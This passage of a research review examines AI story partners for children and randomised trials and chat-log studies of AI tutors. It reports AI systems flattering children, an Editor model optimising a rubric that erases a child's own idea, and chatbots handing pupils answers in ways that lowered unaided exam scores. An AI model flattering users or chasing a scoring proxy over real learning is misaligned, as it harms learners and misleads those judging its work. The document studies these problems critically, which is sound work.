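Applying the result to children is a bigger problem, because the adults had to write as much as the model did and most of them presumably had something to write. In Tinker Tales, children turned down nearly two thirds of the general invitations to add to the story. When a child adds nothing, a model that is good at elaborating can only elaborate on its own draft, so the story ends up being the model's work.

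Fundal and Bizzoni also found that the models wrote more positively than the people. The average difference was small, at 0.093 on a scale where individual turns typically varied by about 0.4. It also depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 averaged 0.154 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.085, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged −0.219, which is more negative than the human average of −0.089. Fundal and Bizzoni suggest that the models were more positive overall because developers remove strongly negative text during training and fine-tuning, but they didn't compare any model before and after preference training.

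Children may also favour a story partner that praises them. In *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent* (2024), a study of eight pairs of parents and children aged 5 to 6, ChatGPT gave positive feedback more often than the parents did, and more of the children chose the sessions with ChatGPT as their favourite. The study is tiny, and praise may not be the reason for their choice. But a developer who trained a story partner on such choices could easily reward praise without checking how it affects the stories.

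### When the better-rated story loses the child's idea

YOLI, a system for children aged 3 to 6, has story quality as an explicit objective. Children place tiles on a board to choose a protagonist, a location, a mood, an important object and an activity. The AI adds a surprise, such as a visit from Santa Claus, and writes all of the text, which a computer voice reads out.

Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, tried to improve these stories with two models, a Writer that drafts the story and an Editor that scores and criticises it before the Writer tries again. The Editor's rubric gives two points for each of six elements, according to whether the story describes it clearly and matches the requested tile. The Writer's prompt also requires a cheerful tone and a happy ending. The process pushes each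 story towards what the Editor rates highly, though it isn't preference training because neither model changes between rounds.

The researchers simulated five rounds for each of about 1,000 tile combinations, without involving children. Every Editor's scores rose. With Google's small Gemma 2 2B as the Editor, the average went from 74% to 91%, and with Llama 3.1 8B it went from 65% to 89%. Most of the improvement came in the first revision.

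Some of the rise may have come from how the Editor was prompted. From the second round on, its instructions included the earlier story and evaluation, identified the new story as a revision, and asked the Editor whether it was an improvement. That alone could lead a model to score the revision slightly higher. In a small preliminary check, however, two professional writers and a YOLI designer found the revisions more coherent and closer to the tiles.

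Keeping to the tiles protects some of a child's choices. A child who picks a cat will be annoyed by a story about a dog, and the rubric penalises such a mismatch. But the rubric gives no points for originality or for anything a child says while playing.

In an invented turn from a version of the game that also records speech, the tiles are a cat, a kitchen, happiness, a heart-shaped soap and washing up, and Santa Claus is the surprise. While placing the soap tile, a child says the soap is afraid of water. The first draft uses this idea, so the cat hides the soap in a dry sock, worries about it, and leaves the dishes dirty until Santa arrives with a tiny umbrella. In the second draft, the cat cheerfully washes up with the soap, and Santa dries the plates.

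| Element | Soap afraid of water | Soap does the washing up |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | 2 | 2 |
| Setting | 2 | 2 |
| Mood | 1 | 2 |
| Important object | 2 | 2 |
| Activity | 0 | 2 |
| Surprise | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **9** | **12** |

The Editor's change raises the score from 75% to 100% but removes the frightened soap, the only thing the child invented. The Editor followed its rubric correctly, since the story had lost points because the soap made the cat anxious and prevented the washing up.

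Adding two points for keeping the child's idea wouldn't be enough, because the first draft would then score 11 and the second 12. The idea would have to be worth more than three points, which is more than any tile is worth. A good Writer might produce a third version, in which the cat washes up with a sponge while the soap watches nervously from a shelf. But the Editor would have no reason to request that version unless the rubric gave credit for the child's idea.

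The same problem would carry over to training. If a developer used the two drafts as a preference pair, DPO would make the conventional story more likely, much as AI judges in tutor training can reward replies that leave the pupil little to do. Valdivia and Burelli plan to calibrate their scores against teachers' judgements and to let children rate the stories. Both would help, but a child might well give top marks to a funny story that no longer contains their idea, so the ratings would still need a separate check on what the child contributed.

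### Learning from an AI or a human story partner

In *Mathemyths*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison of what children learn from AI and human story partners. They built a GPT-based agent that makes up a story with a child and works in mathematical words such as "half" and "equal". They randomly assigned 35 children aged 4 to 8 to this agent or to a researcher who told stories in a similar way, and tested the children's grasp of the words before and after, with a maximum score of 36.

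| Partner | Children | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 19 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 |
| Human | 16 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 2.2 |

The gains did not differ significantly (p = .912), but with so few children the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that the AI was as good as a person. There was no group without a story partner, and some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice. Zhang and colleagues credit the AI with an advantage on definitions because those scores rose significantly with the AI and not with the human. That doesn't establish an advantage, since a gain can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two groups differing reliably.

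The children gave uncertain replies such as "I don't know" to 9.9% of the AI's questions and 1.8% of the human partner's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI's questions were too fantastical. The AI might ask how the characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey, while the researcher asked how they could get through a traffic circle faster.

Their counts of ideas also give a rough measure of authorship. Children with the AI contributed about 0.73 ideas and elaborations per prompt, and the AI contributed about 2.6 per response. With a human partner, the child contributed about 0.98 and the adult 1.9. If the counts are comparable, the children supplied around 22% of the ideas with the AI and 33% with the human. The difference in what the children contributed wasn't statistically significant, so this is only a hint. The counts do show that similar test scores can go with a different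 division of the storytelling. None of these studies tested what children could write alone afterwards, which would be the best evidence of whether a story partner had helped them or replaced them.

A larger experiment suggests that an adult still adds something. *We are stronger together* (Zeng, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied 203 Chinese kindergartners, with an average age of just over five, who spent four weeks on storybooks about mathematics. The children discussed stories the researchers had written rather than inventing their own. The researchers randomly assigned each child to discuss the books with a parent, a robot, or both, or to ordinary reading with a parent.

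Reading with the robot alone improved children's mathematical language, including on a delayed test, but not their numeracy. Children who read with a parent and the robot together gained the most in mathematical language and also improved in numeracy, and those gains lasted. In that condition, however, a research assistant operated the robot remotely, so the children with the best results were working with two people.

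## Randomised trials: what happens to learning

To find out whether an AI tutor helps or harms learners, researchers have to give it to some of them at random and then test everyone without it, which they seldom do. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 tutoring studies they reviewed by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Only 34 reported any outcome for a learner or a task. Ten measured what people had learned, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the other papers had different aims, such as building a simulated student, and did not claim that anyone learned. But even among the 62 studies that gave their tutor an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured learning.

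AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford University, counted 52 papers with causal evidence about AI in schools in November 2026, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies examined tools for students in American schools. The March review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), had found no such studies. It concluded that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, and that results were mixed once they worked alone.

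### Effect sizes, access and use

Trials use different tests, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the tutor} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. For comparison, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD and that of mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The same $d$ can represent different amounts of learning, because a short test on the lesson just taught tends to produce a much larger value than a broad exam at the end of the year.

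Most trials randomise access to a tutor, because researchers can't make pupils use one. The effect of access is the difference between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, including those who ignored it. If only some people take up the offer, the effect of use is roughly

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{share who use it because of the offer}}$$

If a quarter of pupils offered a tutor use it and gain 0.4 SD, while the rest gain nothing, the average effect of the offer is 0.1 SD. Dividing this by the share of pupils who used the tutor (0.25) gives the 0.4 SD gain among users. This works only if the offer itself has no effect on pupils who don't use the tutor. Comparing users with non-users would be much less reliable, because pupils who choose to practise are often already more motivated.

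A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor mostly needs to know the effect of giving pupils access to it. The effect of actually using the tutor matters more for judging whether its behaviour harms the pupils who talk to it.

### A chatbot with and without teaching safeguards

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a tutor's objective against its outcome. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on a set of problems and sat an exam without books or laptops.

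Only the practice period differed. The control pupils had their textbook and notes. Other pupils also had a plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and looked like ChatGPT. The remaining pupils had GPT-4 with teaching safeguards, meaning a prompt that told it to give hints and keep the answer back. The results compare each chatbot with the control group:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
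|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with teaching safeguards | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These figures are percentages of the control group's average, not standard deviations. If the control pupils had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, pupils with the plain chatbot would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Pupils with the safeguarded chatbot would have scored about 68 in practice and roughly 30 in the exam, about the same as the control group.

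This is direct evidence from real pupils that a general assistant can raise practice scores and lower unaided performance. Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look successful. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch.

The safeguarded chatbot was less likely to give answers, and its prompt also contained the correct solution to every problem, common mistakes and teachers' advice on what hints to give. The plain chatbot had none of this and got the problems right only about half the time. Pupils using it therefore saw more complete solutions but also more wrong ones, and the trial can't show how much of the 17% loss came from each. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which reduces one possible cause of harm but makes copying more tempting.

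Both chatbots used the same preference-trained model, GPT-4, so the trial shows how a prompt and some teaching materials can change such an assistant's behaviour. A model trained only to solve problems might have given away just as many answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that pupils will naturally use a helpful assistant to learn.

Pupils using the safeguarded chatbot did much better on practice problems than the control group but learned no more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the chatbot wouldn't give them answers. Pupils may also have relied heavily on the hints, since a pupil who needs five good hints to finish one problem may not be able to start the next.

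Restricting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help, however. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran an experiment with 334 university students who prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor only after reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first.

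This conflicts with the Turkish result less directly than it may seem, because Fischer and colleagues restricted when students could use the tutor, while Bastani and colleagues restricted what it would reveal. Students reading a text to prepare for a paid exam also have less to gain from copying than teenagers working through a problem set. Both trials are evidence against the assumption that making help harder to get is good teaching in itself.

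### Trials that found gains

The largest gains come from a tutor that physics teachers built for their own course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had Harvard undergraduates take one lesson with the AI tutor and another in a well-designed class with plenty of discussion and problem solving, in randomised order. According to Oreopoulos and Low's account of the trial, the tutor roughly doubled learning gains on a test straight after the lesson.

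This result is impressive because the tutor was compared with good teaching. Each student also experienced both conditions, so differences between students can't explain it. But two lessons with an immediate test are weak evidence about a whole course, and Harvard students are unusually good at learning from any kind of teaching. Students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from the effects of working that way.

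Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports a trial in ordinary schools, where teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. The gain came from the teachers and the tutor together, so pupils who use the tutor without a teacher cannot be expected to make the same gain.

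An earlier trial in Ghana had a similar result. Oreopoulos and Low report that Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, raised growth in scores by about 0.36 SD across eleven schools that used it twice a week. They also note that older practice software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. That could partly explain why these results look better than most from richer countries, though the tutors, tests and timetables also differed.

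The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial in Taiwan that compared two ways of choosing practice problems. Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania taught Python to nearly 800 high-school students in a five-month online course after school. All the students had the same AI tutor, which was designed to withhold answers. Half of them, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm picked each problem using the student's earlier answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor.

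Students with the personalised order did better on the final exam, which they took without help. Chung's team equated the difference with six to nine months of extra schooling. That seems very large for a five-month course, and Chung conceded that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Both groups had the same tutor but learned different amounts, so much of what makes a tutoring system effective may lie outside the conversation.

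Unlike most of the training experiments, the trial also used reinforcement learning on real students. However, the algorithm learned which problem to set, and the trial compared it with a fixed list of problems. The trial therefore supports adaptive practice but does not show how to train a tutor's replies.

### Gains in practice that shrink later

In Eedi and Google's first trial, pupils tutored by LearnLM under human supervision did somewhat better on the next unit than pupils tutored by a human alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports on a second trial seven times as large, with 1,179 pupils in ten British schools. From April to July, the pupils spent one lesson a week practising mathematics on Eedi with their teacher in the room.

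Each pupil kept the same kind of help for the whole trial. After a mistake, some got the platform's standard help, some chatted with an expert human tutor, and some chatted with an AI tutor whose messages a human approved. A fourth group had an AI tutor that also received a summary of the pupil's past misconceptions and working habits.

Pupils with a tutor, whether AI or human, again did better during practice. They got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for pupils with the platform's standard help. The AI did about as well as the human tutors, so its earlier lead disappeared. The summaries of pupils' habits added little, perhaps because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer.

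The gains did not appear on Star Maths, a broad standardised test that 916 of the pupils took before and after the trial. Pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with standard help, and pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower. This is probably because tutored pupils covered less material in more depth. A broad test would miss some of what they learned about those few topics, particularly after only ten weekly lessons. But a school that saw only the advantage of 13 to 15 points on follow-up questions would have expected its exam results to improve.

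Both kinds of tutoring seemed to help girls and may have held boys back. If the four groups were equal in size, each contained only about 115 girls and 115 boys who took both tests. Without adjustment for earlier scores, the difference between two groups of 115 has a standard error of about 0.13 SD, so chance could produce quite a large gap. The pattern is worth checking in Eedi's next trial, which began in September with more than 15,000 pupils. There, the AI talks to pupils directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong.

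Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the cleanest test of what an AI tutor adds to practice software. They built a mathematics platform, NUMI, with videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for a single class. The software randomly gave some of them an AI tutor beside the exercise, and the rest used the platform without it. The tutor avoided direct answers and walked pupils through their mistakes step by step. A week later, all the pupils took a short test.

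The software also randomised whether pupils faced a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The rule was meant to give them a reason to understand the tutor's help. Pupils without the rule could move on after a single attempt.

The tutor slowed pupils down in the first exercise, where they completed about one fewer question and spent around 1.6 minutes longer on each question. After a mistake, though, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. The delayed test showed a small benefit only among pupils under the mastery rule. In that group, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question matching their first exercise.

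Three points is about as much as pupils gained from practising the topic at all, so the effect isn't trivial for a single lesson. The pupils showed no such difference on a topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had really helped. But the result is only marginally significant, is the most encouraging of several comparisons, and depends on one test question per type of exercise, so it needs repeating.

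The mastery rule itself is a good example of a proxy that improved without clear evidence of learning. It raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not clearly improve delayed scores on its own. In the first exercise, pupils under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average and got only 1.2 more right. A pupil can also satisfy the rule by persistence. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected number of questions before $k$ correct answers in a row is

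$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}$$

A pupil who gets half the questions right needs 14 questions on average to get three right in a row, even if the pupil learns nothing. An AI tutor trained to get pupils past this three-in-a-row rule quickly would have the same problem as one trained on the next correct answer.

### Small gains when pupils rarely use the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which schools already use, in what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools. The experiment covered 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo gave pupils hints and questions instead of answers. Teachers or specialists led the sessions, usually in groups of four to eight pupils.

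Assignment to the programme raised scores on the district's benchmark test by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and about 0.08 SD in the second year. These figures include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The second-year effect was 0.14 SD when scaled up to a full year of active participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focused on this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

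A district that adopts the programme should expect an effect of about 0.06 to 0.08. The 0.14 figure applies to pupils who stay in the sessions. "Participation" means practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available, so 0.14 is not the effect of talking to Khanmigo. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only about a third of practice days.

The trial can't isolate the tutor's effect. Pupils in the assigned grades did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, on exercises that the software matched to their test scores. Pupils in the other grades had teacher-led work, worksheets and other software. Other research implies that an hour of Khan Academy without Khanmigo produces similar gains, so the extra practice could explain the entire effect. The AI may have helped the few pupils who used it seriously, but the achievement data provide no evidence that it did much for the rest.

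There was also no sign of harm on average, which is reassuring about this programme, with its coaching prompt, scheduled sessions and a teacher nearby. The result is less informative about preference-trained tutors in general, because pupils who hardly talk to a tutor have little chance to pick up bad habits from it. Oreopoulos and Low also registered the state's annual mathematics exam as a main outcome, and those results are not yet available.

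Human encouragement doesn't always fix low use. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Even with time set aside, nearly half the children working independently never used it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. An in-person tutor focused on engagement raised use by one to four minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low, discussing the same work, say achievement did not rise. A few extra minutes a week are probably too little to test whether the platform teaches reading.

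*Interact More, Learn More?* describes a randomised trial in an introductory university marketing course, with a tutor that drew on the course materials. The trial found no significant differences in interest, confidence or academic performance. Among the students with the tutor, those who used it more often did no better, but this comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't rule out a benefit from extra use.

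### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying recent result. The trial tested the University of Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant, a GPT-4o tutor that answers questions from course materials, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomised them within each group. Fifteen of the 30 added the assistant to their classes, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

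Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, which was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Recorded participation on the course website, including quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison. Estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

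In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that the paper doesn't show an AI tutor damaging learning on a large scale, although it may seem to. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those had a single session. The assistant gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a guiding tutor mode, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the term. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low usage alone, since offering a tool that most students ignore should have almost no effect.

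The formula for the effect of use shows how strange the result is. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across the class would mean an average loss among users of

$$\frac{0.29}{0.15} \approx 1.9 \text{ SD}$$

With the same take-up, 0.37 would imply a drop of about 2.5 SD among users, enough to make an average student one of the weakest in the class. A few conversations with a chatbot can't plausibly do that. Either the offer also affected non-users, or much of the difference has nothing to do with the assistant.

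*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), reports that grades also fell among students who did not use the tutor. The post attributes this to the official assistant making AI seem more acceptable, which changed how students approached the course. That is possible, since students could also use ChatGPT and other private tools. If so, the harm came from students seeing AI in general as more acceptable, and little of it came from the tutor's replies.

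Instructors may also have changed how they taught. An instructor who expects the assistant to answer questions might set fewer discussions or quizzes, which would lower recorded participation even if students were as willing to work as before. Grades are also a weaker measure of learning than a common exam, because instructors decide what counts towards them and students do some of the graded work at home with whatever AI they like. In a course that gives marks for online participation, lower participation would directly reduce grades, however much students had learned.

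The small number of instructors makes chance a serious possibility. Students in one class share a teacher, a timetable and a marking style, so their results are not independent. With $N$ students in classes of $m$, the sample is worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent students, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. Here $m$ averages about 79. If $\rho$ were 0.2, an invented but not outlandish value, 2,379 students would count as only about 143. The margin of error on a comparison of two equal halves would be roughly 0.33 SD either way, wider than the effect across all courses.

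Comparing instructors within the same course should reduce this uncertainty by removing differences between subjects, but differences between instructors remain, and there are even fewer instructors to compare. With 15 instructors in each group and classes of equal size, one instructor who marks a standard deviation more strictly than the rest lowers that group's average by about 0.07 SD.

The assistant may still have done harm. Participation fell sharply, and Liu and colleagues found no improvement in homework scores to offset the lower grades. But the trial is much better evidence that a poorly used official chatbot didn't help than that its answers damaged students' learning. The university seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*,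 that the study had produced no clear findings. The campus-wide launch is on hold.

### What each trial varied

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they tested different things:

| Trial | Tutor and comparison | Teacher's role | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, mathematics | GPT-4, plain or with safeguards, against books and notes | Reviewed the topic before practice | Unaided exam in the same session | Plain: 17% lower. Safeguarded: no clear difference |
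| University students with a textbook | AI tutor, available throughout or only after reading, against textbook alone | None in the study period | Paid exam afterwards | 0.23 SD higher; unrestricted access did best |
| Harvard, physics | Purpose-built tutor against an active class | Built the tutor; taught the class | Straight after the lesson | Gains roughly doubled |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | Gemini tutor in class | Led its use | Mathematics scores after eight weeks | 0.26 SD higher |
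| Taiwan, programming | Same tutor, with adaptive or fixed exercises | Little; online course after school | Unaided final exam | Higher with adaptive exercises |
| Britain, mathematics | AI or human tutor against standard help | In the room; human tutors approved AI messages | Unaided standardised test | No gain from AI |
| Tennessee, NUMI | Same platform with or without AI | Gave one lesson and the later test | Unaided, one week later | About 3 points higher on one question, under the mastery rule |
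| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Khan Academy with AI against usual remedial work | Led small groups | Unaided benchmark test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher |
| Maryland, many subjects | GPT-4o assistant against the usual course | Chose materials and settings | Course grades, not strictly unaided | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |

A tutor that gives answers during problem practice harmed learning in the one trial that compared it with a version that held them back. Tutors that guide pupils have mostly produced modest gains or none, with larger gains where teachers built the tutor or led its use. These results fit the idea that doing learners' work for them harms learning, but they can't establish why a model does that work.

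No trial in the table randomised the training objective alone. In the Turkish trial, the results can be attributed to access to each chatbot, and the difference between the chatbots to a package of instructions and prepared solutions. In the textbook experiment, the difference between the two AI groups can be attributed to when the tutor was available. In the Taiwan trial, the choice of exercises caused the effect. The NUMI trial comes closest to isolating an AI tutor, but the measured effect includes the effects of the prompt, the step-by-step help and the nudges to use the tutor.

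In the other trials, the groups differed in more ways. At Harvard, the AI lesson replaced a class, and in Sierra Leone, the AI came with a teacher who organised its use. In the British trial, the better follow-up answers can be attributed to tutoring by chat, but the trial did not include a second AI model with different training. The Khanmigo programme added AI and also changed the amount of practice. At Maryland, randomisation supports conclusions only about the effect of offering the assistant, including any changes in teaching and behaviour that the offer caused.

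A trial of the training objective would compare two tutors built from the same model, with the same prompt, exercises and interface. The developer would train one on general judgements of helpfulness and the other on judgements of teaching quality, and researchers would randomly assign each pupil to one of them. They would need to check whether the tutors behaved differently, whether pupils used them, and whether the groups differed on an unaided test some weeks later.

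Such a trial would need a lot of pupils. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

pupils. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is nearly 1,600 in each group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for earlier scores. The NUMI trial enrolled almost twice the total and randomised each pupil at login, so numbers are not the obstacle.

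Choosing which tutors to compare is harder. After the Turkish trial, few schools would agree to give half their pupils a tutor that gives out answers freely. They might, for example, agree to compare a tutor trained with a strict penalty for revealing solutions with one trained with a milder penalty that allows worked examples. Teachers could reasonably defend either for a pupil meeting a topic for the first time.

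## Records of how students use deployed tutors

When a trial finds that a tutor made little difference, chat logs can help explain why, because they record what students typed, what the tutor replied and when. They can show that a student met every hint with another request for the solution, or that most of a class logged on in the week of the exam. But they leave out work on paper and questions to other chatbots, and they don't measure what students learned. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low found that the median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and that most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The log of a bare answer doesn't show whether the pupil guessed it or worked it out on paper.

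Logs are still a more accurate record of use than surveys. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares students' ChatGPT histories with what they said they used it for. The histories show that 29% of the students had it draft responses, but only 17% reported doing so. Explaining concepts was the most common use in both, at 56% of students in the histories. These figures count students who used ChatGPT for a given purpose at least once, so the same student can count under both drafting and explaining.

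Heavy users also account for most of the records in a log. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 60.8% of 11,406 students at several institutions tried a tutor at least once, and those who did had a median of five sessions. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, while the remaining users had more and more sessions. A typical conversation from late in the semester is therefore weak evidence about a typical student.

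### Asking for answers

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations with five tools in four university courses. Four of the tools were optional tutors instructed to guide students. A biochemistry course used two of them, one after the other, and courses in medical sciences and data science used one each. The remaining conversations, from StudyChat, came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an ordinary assistant for all their coursework.

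The researchers used six measures, and GPT-5 made most of the judgements about language:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Conversational engagement | Length, follow-up questions, references to earlier points, acknowledgements |
| Learning orientation | How far messages explore ideas instead of seeking solutions |
| Scaffolding resistance | How often students reject or sidestep hints and guiding questions |
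| Assignment dependency | Signs that a student is working through set questions |
| Crisis mode | Changes under pressure, such as late-night use and blunter requests |
| Usage concentration | How much of the semester's use falls in a few weeks |

Learning orientation is the total confidence GPT-5 had in the messages it classed as exploratory, divided by its total confidence in all its classifications. For example, one student asked how to convert glycerol into glucose, which GPT-5 classed as exploratory with a confidence of 0.66. The student then asked for example exam questions on metabolism, which it classed as seeking a solution with a confidence of 0.86. The conversation scored

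$$\frac{0.66}{0.66 + 0.86} \approx 0.43$$

By this measure, students mainly sought answers in 66.5% of conversations with the four guiding tutors and explored ideas in 15.5%. In StudyChat, the shares were 92% and 2%. Kobler and colleagues conclude that teachers design these tutors for sustained dialogue, while students mainly use them to get answers.

The glycerol conversation shows a weakness in the 66.5% figure. Asking for practice questions is a good way to revise, but it lowered the student's score. The medical sciences tutor was meant for practice with past exam questions, and it had the lowest learning orientation of the five tools, at 0.13. Its conversations make up a quarter of the sample behind the 66.5%. On the other hand, the sample left out conversations of fewer than four messages, which probably included many students who wanted one quick answer.

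Students also resisted guidance less than the paper's wording implies. The resistance score is essentially

$$\frac{\text{resisted} + 0.5 \times \text{bypassed}}{\text{attempts at guidance}}$$

where resisting means demanding the answer and bypassing means ignoring or avoiding the guidance. The guiding tutors averaged 0.227. Every resisted or bypassed attempt adds at least half a point to the top of the fraction, so students can have resisted or bypassed at most about 45% of attempts in an average conversation. The paper also states that 49% of students "ignored guidance", but that figure fits the score only if it describes the responses that showed resistance, not all responses.

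Students rarely pasted assignment text, according to the results section, although the abstract says they asked for solutions to verbatim assignment questions. Human raters saw no dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked. Software flagged 72% of the medical sciences conversations as assignment-related, compared with 7% for the human raters. It is safer to conclude that many students used their own words to ask for solutions.

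### How deployment changed use

Students treated the optional tutors largely as exam help. The busiest week accounted for 41% to 60% of the semester's use, depending on the tutor, and students' messages became shorter around assessments. StudyChat, which was part of weekly coursework, had no such peak, but its students sought answers even more often.

Kobler and colleagues argue that how a course deploys a tutor predicts use better than the tutor's design or students' preferences do, but their data can't establish this. StudyChat was the only tool built into a course and also the only one without instructions to guide students, so either difference could explain its results. It also came from a different subject, and the study didn't separately measure students' preferences.

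The two biochemistry tutors make a closer comparison because they served the same students. The earlier one, DrMattTabolism, usually gave an answer when pressed and added a question, and its resistance score was 0.156. The later one, DrNucleicAlice, insisted more on asking questions and scored 0.326. This suggests that strictness provokes resistance, but 59.7% of DrNucleicAlice's use fell in a single exam week, when students had less patience for questions. Its published instructions also included explaining the answer to anyone who stayed stuck, so it was perhaps less strict than described.

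Kobler and colleagues also applied their measures to 100 conversations from a Korean university writing course in which students had rated ChatGPT's replies. Satisfaction had a correlation of −0.02 with learning orientation, so a developer who trained a tutor on those ratings would get almost no signal about whether students were exploring ideas or collecting answers. The paper calls this kind of mismatch an "inversion", but that term suggests a negative correlation, not one near zero. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest relationship in either direction.

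### Following the tutor and taking the lead

Preference training and benchmarks usually score the tutor's side of a conversation. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, scored both sides of 9,490 chats from nine datasets. GPT-5-mini rated the tutor's scaffolding on each turn from 1, for giving the answer outright, to 5, for withholding it and asking a small question aimed at the student's exact mistake. It also rated how far the student took control, from 1 for purely following the tutor to 5 for overriding it. The researchers converted this second rating $x$ into uptake, the degree to which the student follows and engages with the help on offer:

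$$u = \frac{3 - x}{2}$$

Uptake therefore runs from +1, when the student follows the tutor completely, to −1, when the student overrides it. In one chat, a tutor asked how many flights of stairs Janice walks if she goes up 15 and down 9. The student answered 24 and scored +1. These are the averages:

| Dataset | Participants | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutors, simulated pupils | 3.70 | 0.75 |
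| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, partly simulated pupils | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human tutors, real pupils | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Model tutors, simulated pupils | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Guiding chatbot, real pupils | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | Guiding chatbot, university students | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | Guiding chatbot, university students | 2.86 | 0.30 |
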